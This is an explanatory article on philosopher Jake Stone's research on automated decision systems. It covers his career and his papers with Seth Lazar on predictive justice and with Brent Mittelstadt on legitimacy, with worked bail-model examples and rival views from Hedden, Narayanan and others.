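# Jake Stone on justice and legitimacy in automated decisions

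## Jake Stone's training, positions and publications

Jake Stone is a doctoral candidate in philosophy at the Australian National University (ANU) in Canberra. He works on automated decision systems. These systems consist of software and the people and institutions around it, and they make or help make decisions about people, such as who gets a loan or who waits for trial in jail. In his published work, he asks when a prediction about a person can be unjust in itself, regardless of how it is used, and what entitles anyone to make decisions about people in this way. He wrote the main paper on the first question with the philosopher Seth Lazar, and the one on the second with Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute.

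### The ANU and the MINT Lab

Stone holds honours degrees in philosophy and in law and a master's degree in data science, according to *Jake Stone*, an undated profile page by MINT Lab. He began his doctorate in 2021, and Lazar chairs his supervisory panel, according to the June 2026 version of Lazar's *Curriculum Vitae*. Stone has since passed his Thesis Proposal Review, which MINT Lab announced in an undated news item. The title of his project, "A Theory of Justice for Algorithmic Systems", echoes *A Theory of Justice*, the 1971 book by the American political philosopher John Rawls, whose account of legitimacy Stone and Mittelstadt later test on automated systems.

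The Machine Intelligence and Normative Theory (MINT) Lab is Lazar's research group. It opened at the ANU in April 2022, and most of its members are philosophers, with some computer scientists and lawyers. Lazar worked on the ethics of war, self-defence and risk before turning to AI. The Australian Research Council, the Templeton World Charity Foundation and the insurer Insurance Australia Group funded the lab, according to *PAIS Doctoral Colloquium*, the Institute for Ethics in AI's page for a 2023 event at Oxford. The research council also gave Lazar a fellowship of just over a million Australian dollars, starting in April 2022, to develop theories of power and its justification and apply them to states and companies that use AI. Stone's topic fits that project closely, but it fits less well with the projects MINT Lab described in March 2026, which concern the moral competence of AI systems,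 the governance of AI agents, and political philosophy for a world with artificial general intelligence.

Lazar is moving from the ANU to Johns Hopkins University in the United States, though the dates conflict. The lab's news log dates the lab's relocation to January 2025. Lazar's CV lists his ANU professorship as running into 2026 and the Johns Hopkins post as "incoming" from that year. The later date is more plausible. MINT Lab's *All Updates* still carried the ANU's name in December 2025, and in June 2026 an announcement to the ANU's philosophers, *Thursday Seminar, June 11th* (Pearson, 2026), still called him "our very own Seth Lazar". The move seems to have changed little for Stone so far. The lab's March 2026 page, which already placed Lazar at Johns Hopkins, included Stone among its PhD students, and in June Lazar still listed himself as chair of Stone's panel.

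### Oxford and Berlin

Stone also has profile pages at two European institutes. In June 2026, the Oxford Internet Institute, a department of the University of Oxford, listed him as a PhD candidate at the ANU. The Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin links him to a research project on the "Ethics and Governance of Innovation" on its page *Jake Stone*, but gives no job title or start date.

More is public about the project than about Stone's role in it. It runs from 2025 to 2030, according to the Weizenbaum Institute's *Ethics and Governance of Innovation*. The Hasso Plattner Institute, a German computer science institute, funds the project and is a partner in it, along with the Oxford Internet Institute. The project's researchers ask, among other things, whether current technical, organisational and regulatory tools for making AI trustworthy are fit for purpose, whether AI development could become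 a regulated public service profession, and whom technological innovation is supposed to benefit. Stone's philosophical work on the justification of automated decisions would fit this research.

The Oxford and Berlin connections probably have a common origin. Lazar mentions in the CV that Stone has been offered a postdoctoral post with Sandra Wachter. According to TechTarget's *Sandra Wachter*, Wachter is professor of technology and regulation at the Oxford Internet Institute, holds a Humboldt professorship at the Hasso Plattner Institute, and leads the Oxford research programme on the governance of emerging technologies. The Weizenbaum project works closely with that programme. The Berlin affiliation could therefore be the post Lazar mentions, or a step towards it, but this is a guess from overlapping names, and it is unclear whether Stone accepted the offer.

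There is no sign of a finished thesis either. Lazar gives the year of the degree for former students who have graduated, but only the starting year for Stone. Stone was therefore about five years into the doctorate in mid-2026.

The two English-language profiles describe his subject a little differently. On the MINT page, he is developing "a theory of justice for algorithmic systems". On the Oxford page, he "develops theories of fairness and legitimacy for algorithmic systems". Both give the same practical aim of guiding the ethical use of automated decision-making in industry. The profiles are undated, and their wording may reflect only the interests of each institution, so the differences don't establish that his work has shifted from one grand theory to two narrower ones, or from justice to legitimacy.

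### The papers

The older of the two main papers is *On the Site of Predictive Justice*, in which Lazar and Stone argue that a predictive model that works worse for people who are already disadvantaged can deserve moral criticism for that alone, apart from the effects of any decision. Lazar presented versions of the paper at Princeton, Harvard and the ANU in 2022, and at Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI in 2023.

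Lazar also presented *On the Site of Predictive Justice* in 2023 at the Association for Computing Machinery's Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT), a leading meeting for research on the ethics of AI. The handout credits Stone as co-author. Because the paper was "non-archival", the association published only an abstract and a pointer to the full version, leaving Lazar and Stone free to submit the paper to a journal. The full version appeared in *Noûs*, a general philosophy journal. The lab dates the publication to August 2023, but the issue that carries it (volume 58, number 3, pages 730–754) is from 2024.

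The second paper, *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, began as a preprint in April 2024. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024) argue that a decision system can be fair, accurate and popular while the people who run it still have no right to the power it gives them. An early bibliographic entry lists the paper as forthcoming at FAccT 2024, but it is unclear whether either author presented it there. The *ACM Journal on Responsible Computing* accepted it on 8 January 2025 and published it on 29 March. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, an American philanthropy, and Britain's Department of Health and Social Care supported the work.

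Stone and Mittelstadt changed the conclusion of their abstract between the 2024 preprint and the 2025 journal version, *Legitimate power, illegitimate automation*. In the preprint, they concluded that the prevailing philosophical understanding of legitimacy was "ill-suited" to judging automated systems. In the journal version, they wrote that the consent of those affected, or reasons that all reasonable people could accept, can justify some systems, and that democratic authorisation is a more promising and more widely usable ground. The change is mostly not a reversal, because they had already promised a "cautiously optimistic" treatment of democratic authorisation in the preprint's introduction, which the new abstract matches better.

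Stone's list at PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers, includes one further publication. "The Political Philosophy of Machine Learning for the Here and Now" is a review article he wrote alone, published in 2025 in the *European Journal of Political Theory*. He compares two books as examples of how political philosophers might approach machine learning: *Political Theory of the Digital Age*, in which Mathias Risse tries to update liberal-egalitarian thought for the digital century, and *Algorithms for the People* by Josh Simons.

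### From a score to a decision

Both main papers presuppose some familiarity with how these systems work. Stone and Mittelstadt define an automated decision system broadly, to include machine learning and other computational methods in both public offices and private firms. Their examples include university admissions, employee screening, predictive policing, immigration and healthcare recommendations. The automation can be partial, so a judge who reads a computer's risk score and then rules as he or she thinks best is still part of such a system.

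The company that built the software is also a decision-maker. Stone and Mittelstadt's example is COMPAS, a risk-assessment tool for criminal courts made by the American firm Northpointe. They argue that by designing the tool, Northpointe gained an influence over pretrial detention that had previously belonged to the state, while judges gained a new and more opaque way of reaching their rulings. One system can thus have several decision-makers, some of whom never meet the decision subject, who is the person the decision concerns, such as a defendant, loan applicant or patient.

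Suppose a court wants help with bail decisions. A developer collects the records of past defendants whom judges released before trial. Each record contains what the court knew at the time, such as age, charge and earlier convictions, and whether the police arrested the person again before the trial. A learning algorithm looks for patterns that connect what the court knew with whether the person was arrested again. The resulting model gives a new defendant a score, such as 0.35. If the model is well calibrated, about 35 in every 100 released defendants with that score will be arrested again before trial.

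That is a prediction, and somebody has to choose a threshold to turn it into a decision. If the court recommends detention at 0.3 and above, this defendant probably stays in jail unless the judge overrules the recommendation, but if the threshold is 0.5, the same defendant goes home. Lazar draws this distinction in the 2023 handout, where a prediction is an inference from past experience to new cases and a decision is what somebody does with the model. Much of the argument about predictive justice depends on this distinction.

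Philosophers also dispute whether a threshold is the right way to make decisions. "Fairness and randomness in decision-making", a 2025 article in *Synthese*, argues that thresholds are sometimes unfair and that a lottery would be fairer, according to its abstract on PhilPeople.

The system will make two kinds of mistakes wherever the threshold is set. A false positive is a prediction of something that does not happen, as when the model flags a defendant who would not have been arrested again. A false negative is a failure to predict something that does happen, as when the model does not flag a defendant whom the police later arrest again. "Positive" here means only that the model predicts the event, which is usually bad for the person concerned. In an invented group of 1,000 defendants, 200 would have a new arrest if released and 800 would not.

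| Threshold for detention | Defendants flagged | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 300 | 160 (20% of the 800) | 60 (30% of the 200) |
| 0.5 | 150 | 60 (7.5% of the 800) | 110 (55% of the 200) |

The percentages are the false positive rate, which is a share of the people who would not be arrested again, and the false negative rate, which is a share of those who would. Raising the threshold spares 100 people an unnecessary detention but leads to 50 more releases that end in an arrest. Changing the threshold cannot improve both rates at once, so the developer would need a better model, which usually means more or better information about the defendants. Otherwise the court has to decide how many unnecessary detentions it will accept to prevent one new arrest, and it cannot settle that with statistics.

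Stone and Mittelstadt use this trade-off as an example of a question on which reasonable people will disagree, but the preprint's wording is easy to misread. They write that prioritising false negative rates favours keeping people who might not reoffend out of prison, and that prioritising false positives favours community safety. On the usual definitions, this is right only if "prioritising" an error means tolerating it, because a court has to reduce false positives to protect harmless defendants and false negatives to protect the public.

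In real courts, the error that harms the decision subject is also the harder one to count. When a released defendant commits a crime, there is a victim and a police file. When a court detains somebody who would have done nothing, no event reveals the mistake, because the person was in a cell. Lenders have the same difficulty. If a bank's model wrongly predicts that an applicant will default, the bank turns the applicant away and never finds out, whereas every bad loan it grants shows up in its accounts.

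The table also doesn't show differences between groups, because its rates are averages over everybody. Suppose that of the 800 defendants who would have stayed out of trouble, 600 belong to one social group and 200 to another. The lower threshold could wrongly flag 90 people in the first group and 70 in the second. The overall false positive rate would still be 20%, but it would be 15% for the larger group and 35% for the smaller one.

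## Predictive justice: when a model's unequal performance is itself a wrong

In the invented bail example, the model wrongly flagged 15% of the harmless defendants in one group and 35% of those in the other. Lazar and Stone think people have been wronged even before a court acts on those scores, though many would disagree. They try to explain what is wrong with the model itself.

The handout for *On the Site of Predictive Justice* rejects two positions. "Maximalists" want developers to forget abstract fairness criteria and build just societies. A maximalist would ask which version of the bail model does most to make policing and punishment less unequal. "Minimalists" want developers to focus on how well the model performs and leave its social harms to policy-makers. For a minimalist, the 35% is something the court should know before it chooses a threshold, but not a moral failing in the model.

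Lazar and Stone think that a predictive model is subject to moral norms as well as epistemic ones (the standards of good evidence and sound inference). They call these moral norms "explanatorily distinct" from the norms on decisions, meaning that the model's injustice doesn't consist in its leading to an unjust decision. Even if the court ignored the bail scores or corrected for the gap, the model could still be open to criticism.

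The idea has a precedent in recent work on belief. Some philosophers think that a belief can wrong somebody even if the believer never acts on it, which they call a doxastic wrong. Brian Hedden recounts a standard example in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021). In 1995, John Hope Franklin, an African American historian, hosted a dinner at the Cosmos Club the evening before he received the Presidential Medal of Freedom. A woman handed him her coat check and asked him to fetch her coat. Suppose she had inferred that he was staff because most Black men in the building were. Even if her evidence had been good and she had kept the thought to herself, it seems that she would still have wronged him.

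In the abstract of *On the Site of Predictive Justice*, Lazar and Stone say only that their theory is "related" to doxastic wrong, and the analogy is loose. A model has no beliefs, and its injustice lies in a pattern of errors across a group, whereas the woman at the club misjudged one man. The closest counterpart to a believer is the person or organisation that endorses the model, and Lazar and Stone do pay attention to who that is.

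### The predictive justice principle

Lazar and Stone hold that a model is predictively just only if no one could improve its performance for systematically disadvantaged groups without disproportionately reducing it for systematically advantaged groups.

"Only if" makes this a necessary condition, so a model that fails it is unjust, though meeting it doesn't rule out other kinds of injustice. "Systematically disadvantaged" limits the principle to groups that already suffer from background injustice. A speech recogniser that works badly for people with hay fever is defective, but the principle doesn't apply unless those people are also socially disadvantaged. Lazar and Stone call the principle "political, not welfarist" for this reason. They leave open which groups count and how to treat people who belong to several.

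"Disproportionate" means that the principle permits a gap in performance if closing it would impose too great a loss on the advantaged group, but does not permit developers to refuse every loss to that group. In an invented example, a model assesses 9,000 people from an advantaged group and 1,000 from a disadvantaged one, and the developer can choose any of three versions.

| Model | Accuracy, advantaged group | Accuracy, disadvantaged group | Total errors |
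|---|---|---|---|
| A | 92% | 78% | 940 |
| B | 91% | 86% | 950 |
| C | 87% | 88% | 1,290 |

Model A is unjust because replacing it with B would raise accuracy by eight percentage points for the disadvantaged group and lower it by one for the advantaged group, which is hardly a disproportionate loss. But B makes ten more errors in total because the advantaged group is so much larger. A developer who simply maximised overall accuracy would therefore choose A, so ordinary good practice can produce an unjust model.

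Model C is harder to judge. Moving from B to C would improve performance by two percentage points for the disadvantaged group and reduce it by four for the advantaged group. Somebody who gives strong priority to the disadvantaged might accept that loss, in which case B is unjust too, while somebody else would call it disproportionate. The principle doesn't specify how much loss to one group is acceptable for a given gain to the other, or whether to compare percentages or numbers of people. The move from A to B gains much more than it loses in percentages, but it replaces 80 errors with 90.

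### Why the gap matters morally

Lazar and Stone's argument for the principle starts from the empirical claim that people who build representations of the world tend to treat the experience of advantaged groups as normal and optimise for it. They see this in sensors, censuses, medical research and computer vision, all of which work better for people who are already better off. The resulting ignorance about everybody else helps to sustain the injustice.

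If that is true, they see two reasons to prioritize disadvantaged groups when developing a model. The backward-looking reason is that past injustice helped produce the gap, so developers should help repair it. The forward-looking reason is that developers should not contribute to, or take part in, the cultural assumptions that sustain injustice.

The forward-looking reason may conflict with the claim that the wrong is independent of a model's effects, because sustaining injustice sounds like an effect. Lazar and Stone could reply that taking part in an unjust practice is wrong even when one person's part makes no difference. Many people think this about joining in a racist joke that nobody else hears about. That reply would keep the wrong separate from any particular decision, but critics could dispute the idea of complicity it relies on.

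Some predictive injustices are worse than others. Lazar and Stone first consider how much of the underperformance the developer could have avoided. They excuse gaps that come from a "genuinely innocent statistical artefact", such as inframarginality, where error rates differ only because risks are distributed differently within each group. If one group contains mostly clear cases and another mostly borderline ones, even an excellent model will make more mistakes about the second group.

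The cause of the gap also matters. Exam-invigilation software can work worse for students with darker skin partly because cameras use lighter skin as the default, and Lazar and Stone think such a history makes the injustice more serious. The power of whoever endorses the model matters too. Other things being equal, it is worse for a state to endorse an unjust model than for an individual, and worse for a large technology company than for a small contractor.

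These considerations can conflict. Suppose poverty has put many of one group's defendants in the borderline range, and no available information would separate the risky ones from the rest. The developer could not have avoided the gap, which counts as an excuse, but the gap has an unjust cause, which makes it worse. The model satisfies the principle as worded, since nobody could improve it. The injustice would then lie in society and perhaps in the decision to use the model at all.

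### Keeping predictions apart from decisions

Lazar and Stone concede that the justice of outcomes and procedures matters more than predictive justice. But they give three reasons not to judge a model by the outcomes it produces, though that would be simpler.

First, a judge who detains a defendant wants to justify the detention by pointing to the prediction. That justification is circular if the developer has already judged the prediction good because it leads to the right detentions. Lazar and Stone also fear a slippery slope towards building models to support political ends. Finally, a developer who adjusts a model to bring about their own idea of a just society may bypass the democratic process.

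But error rates depend on the threshold, and choosing a threshold seems to be a decision. Lazar and Stone therefore propose testing performance over a range of reasonable thresholds. For the bail model, a developer could compare the two groups' error rates at 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. If one group fares worse at all of them, the criticism doesn't depend on which one the court chooses. The court can still choose any threshold within the range, and it was never entitled to choose an unreasonable one.

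This only "mitigates" the circularity, as Lazar and Stone put it, because somebody still has to decide which thresholds are reasonable. A harder problem is that the purpose of a prediction can change which errors are bad. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, some critics imagine using COMPAS, the criminal risk tool, to offer prisoners beneficial services. A high false positive rate for Black prisoners seems unfair to them if it leads to jail, but not if it leads to extra help. A range of thresholds doesn't solve this, since it covers only stricter and looser versions of one use. The developer needs to know at least what kind of decision the model is for before saying which group it serves worse. So the prediction can't be judged entirely by itself, though we can still criticise the model before seeing what the court does.

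### Hedden's coins

The wider dispute about fairness metrics also began with COMPAS. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that the tool wrongly labelled Black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants. Its maker, Northpointe, replied that the tool's predictions were equally accurate for both groups. Computer scientists then proved that a model can't satisfy both kinds of standard when the groups reoffend at different rates, unless it predicts perfectly. Many people concluded that some unfairness was inevitable.

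Hedden concludes instead that most of the standards were never requirements of fairness. He imagines people who each receive a random coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads. The people then go at random into one of two rooms, and an algorithm predicts heads for anyone whose coin is labelled above 0.5 and tails for everyone else. None of this is unfair to anyone on account of their room, and no other algorithm could predict better. But suppose the coins are distributed between the rooms as follows, and land heads exactly as often as their labels imply.

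| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coin labels | 12 at 0.75, 8 at 0.125 | 10 at 0.6, 10 at 0.4 |
| People whose coins land heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Heads predictions that are right | 75% | 60% |
| All errors | 4 of 20 | 8 of 20 |

The algorithm makes twice as many mistakes about people in Room B, even though the rooms contain equal numbers of "heads people". This is a pure case of inframarginality, since Room B is full of coins that are close to fair. Hedden checks eleven statistical criteria of fairness and finds that the algorithm violates all of them except calibration within groups. That criterion requires that, in each group, the share of people with a given score who turn out positive matches the score. Hedden concludes that none of the other ten is necessary for fairness, although a violation might still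 be evidence that something is wrong.

Lazar and Stone accept that there is no predictive injustice in the coin case, because an innocent artefact explains the gap, nothing is at stake and there is no background injustice. They think the case starts to look less fair if the game is repeated under the same conditions with benefits and burdens attached, and less fair again if the people in one room already suffer from systematic injustice. In their view, Hedden removes the features that cause real injustice and then assumes that the verdict will still hold when those features are put back.

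Hedden anticipates part of this. He argues that adding payoffs wouldn't make the algorithm unfair to anyone because of their room, so he and Lazar and Stone have different intuitions on this point. He also considers a version in which people acquired their features through an unfair process, but he still assigns them to rooms at random, so the unfairness has nothing to do with the groups he compares. He accepts that race and gender are different, because they shape both people's features and their behaviour. His example shows convincingly that a criterion can fail in one fair case, which is all he needs. It doesn't show that the same gap is harmless where one group has a history of oppression.

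A simpler reason why the coins don't threaten the predictive justice principle is that the labels already contain everything there is to know, so nobody could make the algorithm more accurate for Room B. Even if Room B's members were systematically disadvantaged, the algorithm would still meet the principle's accuracy standard. Hedden argues against requiring equal rates, which Lazar and Stone don't require.

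Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022), in *People are not coins*, criticise the example on other grounds. One can learn a coin's chance of landing heads by tossing that coin many times. A court can't repeatedly release the same defendant, so it has to rely on data about similar people. Viganò and colleagues argue that this is morally different because people have a claim to be treated as individuals. They also argue that criteria which are unnecessary for predictions from one person's own data might still be necessary for predictions from other people's. Hedden partly answers this by extending his argument to any well-calibrated prediction of reoffending or loan default. Sabera raises a related worry about criminal justice in *Beyond “Fairness”*, arguing that reforms to make tools like COMPAS fairer cannot fix their violation of the right to be treated as an individual. If Sabera is right,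 a model could fully satisfy the predictive justice principle and still be unacceptable in sentencing.

### Policing by records and by camera

A more recent objection is that the principle overlooks the kind of evidence a model uses. In *Evidence Without Injustice*, Loi, Di Bello and Cangiotti (2025) compare two imaginary police systems. One uses historical crime data to predict where crime will occur and sends extra patrols there. The other uses cameras spread evenly across a city. When somebody reports a violent crime, it scans nearby footage and directs officers to the scene. Both systems send police more often to minority neighbourhoods, where segregation and disinvestment have concentrated violent crime, and police mistakenly stop more innocent residents there. Yet the system based on historical data seems less fair. Loi and colleagues argue that Lazar and Stone can't explain why, since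 both systems operate in the same unjust society.

Their own explanation is a counterfactual test of whether a piece of evidence would still be informative in a similar world without the relevant injustice. Camera footage would still show who was at the scene. Records of past crime in a segregated neighbourhood would probably lose much of their predictive value, because crime would be spread more evenly without segregation and poverty. Records of pickpocketing at a busy station would remain informative, since crowds attract pickpockets in a just society too.

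Evidence that fails the test can still be used. Loi and colleagues recommend more caution in using it to punish or restrict people, but they think the failure can strengthen the case for using it to help them. If injustice has raised a community's risk of diabetes, that is a further reason to direct prevention programmes there.

Lazar and Stone have a partial reply, because they consider why a model underperforms as well as how unjust the society is. They say that training on an unjust past makes the wrong worse. Police records reflect where officers patrolled as well as where crimes happened, so a model trained on them may make extra mistakes about heavily policed neighbourhoods. Evenly placed cameras would not have that fault. So in realistic cases, the cause of the errors could distinguish the two systems.

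But Loi and colleagues also imagine adjusting the evidence required to send a patrol until both systems have equal false positive rates. They think the historical system would still seem worse, and if they are right, its errors cannot fully explain why. The objection succeeds here because the principle concerns how well a model performs, and two models can perform equally well on evidence with very different histories. This limits the principle's scope more than it refutes it, since the principle is only a necessary condition and was never meant to capture everything that can be wrong with a model. The counterfactual test is also mainly a guide to using evidence, so one could accept both the test and the principle. But as the test's inventors acknowledge, nobody can observe a world without segregation to see which correlations would survive.

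Loi and colleagues rename Lazar and Stone's principle "Predictive Parity", but that term usually means that positive predictions are correct equally often for each group. Northpointe defended COMPAS with a standard of this kind. A model can meet that standard and still fail Lazar and Stone's principle, for instance if its developer could easily have made it more accurate for the disadvantaged group.

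### Whole systems instead of models

The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan doubts that it makes sense to ask whether a model is fair. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) argues that fairness belongs to whole decision systems, including the organisation that runs them, the people they affect and the society around them. Even if ProPublica had found no racial gap in COMPAS, he suggests, it would still be questionable whether a state may jail people for crimes they might commit, and whether defendants could understand and challenge their scores.

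Stone's best evidence comes from Kentucky, where risk assessment in bail decisions benefited white defendants more than Black ones. This happened because judges in mostly white rural counties became more lenient when they received the scores, while judges in more racially mixed urban areas changed less, not because the model was more biased than the judges. Within the same county, release rates rose by similar amounts for Black and white defendants. Nobody could have found the disparity by testing the model's error rates, at any threshold.

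Hiring software shows a different gap in the fairness approach. Narayanan describes a video-interview tool that gave a candidate much higher scores when somebody digitally added a bookshelf to the background. Such a tool could be equally useless for every group. It would then pass a bias audit but still waste everyone's time and demean people, mostly applicants for low-paid work. Even an accurate prediction can be the wrong goal. Two students may be equally likely to drop out of college, one because of poor grades and the other to found a company, but only the struggling student needs academic help. Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, review research on choosing interventions by their likely benefit.

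These cases are strong reasons not to treat a fair model as a fair system, but weaker reasons to think that models are beyond moral criticism. Lazar and Stone agree that outcomes and procedures matter more, and Narayanan lists cases in which criticism of a model did some good, such as Amazon's decision to scrap a gender-biased CV screener. He accepts fairness metrics as diagnostics that can reveal a problem in the wider system, but rejects using them as constraints that a model must satisfy.

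The sharper disagreement is over who should decide. Lazar and Stone make predictive justice the particular responsibility of the people who design and deploy models, partly to stop engineers from imposing their politics through outcomes. Narayanan argues that deciding how far to correct for past injustice is already political, and that technologists in the public sector lack the authority to do it. In choosing between models B and C, somebody has to decide whether a two-point gain for one group justifies a four-point loss for another, and an engineer has no special expertise in that. Lazar and Stone could let public officials decide how much loss to one group is acceptable for a given gain to another, and leave engineers to find models that meet that standard, much as they already leave the choice of threshold to the court. Their principle would still hold, but engineers could no longer apply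 it on their own.

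## Why a fair or popular system can still lack legitimacy

If public officials should decide how much one group may lose for another group's gain, they need to be entitled to do so. Stone and Mittelstadt call that entitlement legitimacy. They understand it as a relation between the people who wield power through an automated system and the people subject to it. The relation is legitimate when holding that power is morally permissible. Even a bail tool that satisfies the predictive justice principle could fail this test.

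They define power as the ability to decide unilaterally on matters that affect other people's interests. Lazar uses a similar definition in a handout titled *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, adding that the powerful party faces no meaningful retaliation. A bank has power over loan applicants under this definition, even if it treats them kindly.

Other philosophers ask more of a legitimate authority. Reglitz (2015), in *Political legitimacy without a claim*, considers both whether an authority may make rules and whether its subjects have decisive moral reasons to follow them. Stone and Mittelstadt's definition covers only the permission to hold power, so it doesn't settle whether a defendant should obey an order from an illegitimate system.

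### When automation creates a new power

Stone and Mittelstadt think a properly authorised power stays legitimate, so an office doesn't have to justify its authority again every time it adopts a new computer system. But new power relations need legitimation, and so do existing ones that automation has altered.

In their example, COMPAS gave Northpointe new influence over detention and changed the judges' existing power. Lazar (2024) explains in *Automatic Authorities* that Northpointe's chief executive could affect bail decisions across several American jurisdictions by choosing one understanding of fairness over another. Previously, such influence was possible only through the proper legislative and judicial processes.

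The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich, a critic of calls to "democratise AI", denies that AI creates any new need for legitimation. The bail case gives this view some support, because the legislature still writes the bail law, the court chose to use the tool, and the judge still signs the order. If they all hold their power rightfully, it is hard to see what else needs authorising.

Stone and Mittelstadt reply that the old authorisation doesn't cover the new arrangement, because COMPAS changed both who influences detention and how judges decide on it. The strength of this reply depends on how much judges rely on the scores. If they ignored the scores, Northpointe would have about as much power as the publisher of a legal textbook. But Calo and Citron (2021), in *The Automated Administrative State*, point to a strong psychological tendency to defer to a computer's findings. Where judges defer,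 the company has real power that nobody voted to give it.

An agency can also gain power without a vendor. The Australian government was already entitled to recover overpaid benefits when its "Robodebt" system sent out thousands of debt notices. The system calculated debts by averaging people's income. Lazar's 2022 paper, which has the same title as the handout, argues that the government had no right to apply that rule. The government's formal power had not changed, but in practice it could now demand money on grounds that no one had authorised. Himmelreich's view fits such cases badly. Still, Stone and Mittelstadt need a way to say how much a power must change before it needs new legitimation, since almost any new office software changes something. They could start with Lazar's three measures of power: how large its effects are, how many of a person's choices it reaches, and how many people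 are subject to the same decision-maker.

### Being believed legitimate

Stone and Mittelstadt first describe a confusion between being legitimate and being thought legitimate. For the German sociologist Max Weber, a regime has legitimacy when its subjects believe its rule is rightful, whether because of tradition, a leader's charisma or the law. Stone and Mittelstadt call this descriptive legitimacy and contrast it with normative legitimacy, which depends on whether power actually meets the conditions that make it morally permissible.

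Social scientists can measure descriptive legitimacy. *AI for EU decision making* (2021) reports an online experiment in which 572 people assessed decisions by EU politicians, by an AI system, or by both together. They considered the existing arrangements the most democratic. They rated the quality of the mixed system's process and results no differently from the politicians', but tended to see decisions by AI alone as illegitimate. These ratings would be useful to a government considering such a system, but they do not establish whether it has the right to introduce one.

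Stone and Mittelstadt use two corporate scandals to show that public belief in an organisation's legitimacy can be badly wrong. Enron was among the most admired companies in the United States until its accounting fraud came to light in 2001. Volkswagen sold diesel cars as clean, but their software recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. In both cases, the public based its trust on false information that the company had supplied.

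They think automation widens the gap for three reasons. Institutions such as courts and hospitals use automated systems, so people may extend their trust in the institution to software they have never thought about. Automated results also look objective. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023), in *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, describe essay-grading software that learns to copy teachers' marks. Its grades are as subjective as the teachers' were, but people may be less inclined to question them. Finally, many systems are secret. Calo and Citron's example is the US No-Fly List, which flagged veterans and toddlers because crude matching software could not tell similar names apart. The government would neither say who was on the list nor explain its decisions, so most travellers could not find out whether the list deserved their confidence.

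Public beliefs about legitimacy can still push a company to behave better. Barocas and colleagues point out that people who think a powerful firm is illegitimate will find ways to resist it, notably through the law, and that its competitors may benefit. When Apple made it harder for Facebook to track iPhone users, the public supported the change despite Facebook's protests. But this pressure works only on what the public can see, and a company may find it cheaper to improve its reputation than to change its conduct.

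Lazar gives a reason to think the two kinds of legitimacy are not entirely separate. Imagine that a town uses a computer to pick 1,000 residents at random as litter constables, tells only the people chosen, and keeps no record. The next day one of them orders you to pick up some rubbish. The town did authorise this person, but neither of you can show it, and Lazar concludes that the attempt to confer authority has failed. If that is right, power can be legitimate only if people are able to form a justified belief that it is. A firm's popularity is not enough to meet this condition, because citizens must be able to check the belief.

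### Who, how and what

The second confusion is between legitimacy and other good qualities of a decision system. Stone and Mittelstadt separate them using three questions from Lazar, but they name the answers differently. They use "legitimacy" for the "who" question, while Lazar uses it for the "how" question.

| Question | Lazar's term | Applied to a bail tool |
|---|---|---|
| What is the power used for? | Substantive justification | Is preventing new arrests a good enough reason to jail people before trial? |
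| How is it used? | Procedural legitimacy | Are similar defendants treated alike, and can they contest their scores? |
| Who may use it? | Proper authority | What entitles the court and the vendor to shape these decisions? |

An institution can meet one requirement of legitimacy but not another. In the handout, Lazar says that Facebook's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts, follows proper procedures but lacks authority, and that Australia has the authority to run its asylum system but runs it in the wrong way.

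Stone and Mittelstadt argue that none of accuracy, fairness, efficiency or expertise establishes who may decide. They classify the first three as answers to "how", because these set minimum standards for making decisions. Expertise helps with both "how" and "what", since experts make fewer mistakes and understand the goals they are meant to pursue.

Their main example is a friend who is bad with money, spends on impulse, and likes risky investments. You have an excellent investment record, care about your friend, and would manage the money carefully and honestly. You would clearly make better decisions, but that doesn't entitle you to take over your friend's bank account. Similarly, you may not play a stranger's chess moves just because you have spotted better ones.

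They do allow that "how" and "what" can make power illegitimate, though not that they can make it legitimate. If a legislature lets an agency use a power only fairly and for a stated purpose, the agency exceeds its authority when it acts unfairly or for another purpose. *The root of algocratic illegitimacy* similarly argues that opacity makes rule by algorithm illegitimate only by leading to violations of people's rights.

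Good ends can also make it right to use an illegitimate power. The government of apartheid South Africa had no right to rule, but it was still permissible for it to enforce the law against murder. Stone and Mittelstadt think the importance of preventing murder outweighs the objection that the government was illegitimate, but doesn't answer it. Lazar makes the same distinction in the handout, where he says that a worthy goal can override an objection to power, but only the right procedures and the right people can remove it.

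After arguing that answers to "how" and "what" questions cannot make a system legitimate, Stone and Mittelstadt end section 3.2 of the preprint by saying that legitimacy should rest on "answers to 'what' questions". This is plainly a slip, because their argument requires "who". The abstract of the 2025 journal version has a different ending from the preprint's, but it accuses other researchers of conflation in the same words.

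### Whether other researchers made the mistake

Stone and Mittelstadt criticise Barocas and colleagues, among others. They say that the group's textbook chapter treats limits on accuracy as threats to legitimacy and partly equates legitimacy with having acceptable goals. There is good evidence for this in the chapter's discussion of child-protection tools whose AUC, a common measure of accuracy, is between 0.7 and 0.8. If you picked one child for whom the predicted outcome occurred and one for whom it did not, such a tool would give the first child the higher score 70 to 80% of the time. Barocas and colleagues then ask, "what is the accuracy threshold for legitimacy?" On Stone and Mittelstadt's view there is no such threshold, because even perfect accuracy wouldn't entitle anyone to separate a family.

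But Barocas and colleagues are mostly asking a different question, because they define legitimacy as whether it is morally justifiable to use automated methods at all in a given situation. A school may have undisputed authority to grade its pupils and still be wrong to let software grade their essays. In that case, who has the authority to grade is already settled, and the software's accuracy is relevant to whether the school should use it. Legitimate use and a legitimate user therefore need different standards, and much of the disagreement is about what "legitimacy" means.

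The chapter does touch on "who". When a policy is vague, programmers may fill the gaps themselves, "effectively usurping the authority to define policy". Barocas and colleagues also share the worry that debates about fairness can prop up an unjust institution. The first confusion is a fairer charge against them than the second, because they introduce legitimacy as something institutions need to function, since people have to believe that institutions are aligned with social values. They then define it as a moral question without explaining how the two ideas are connected.

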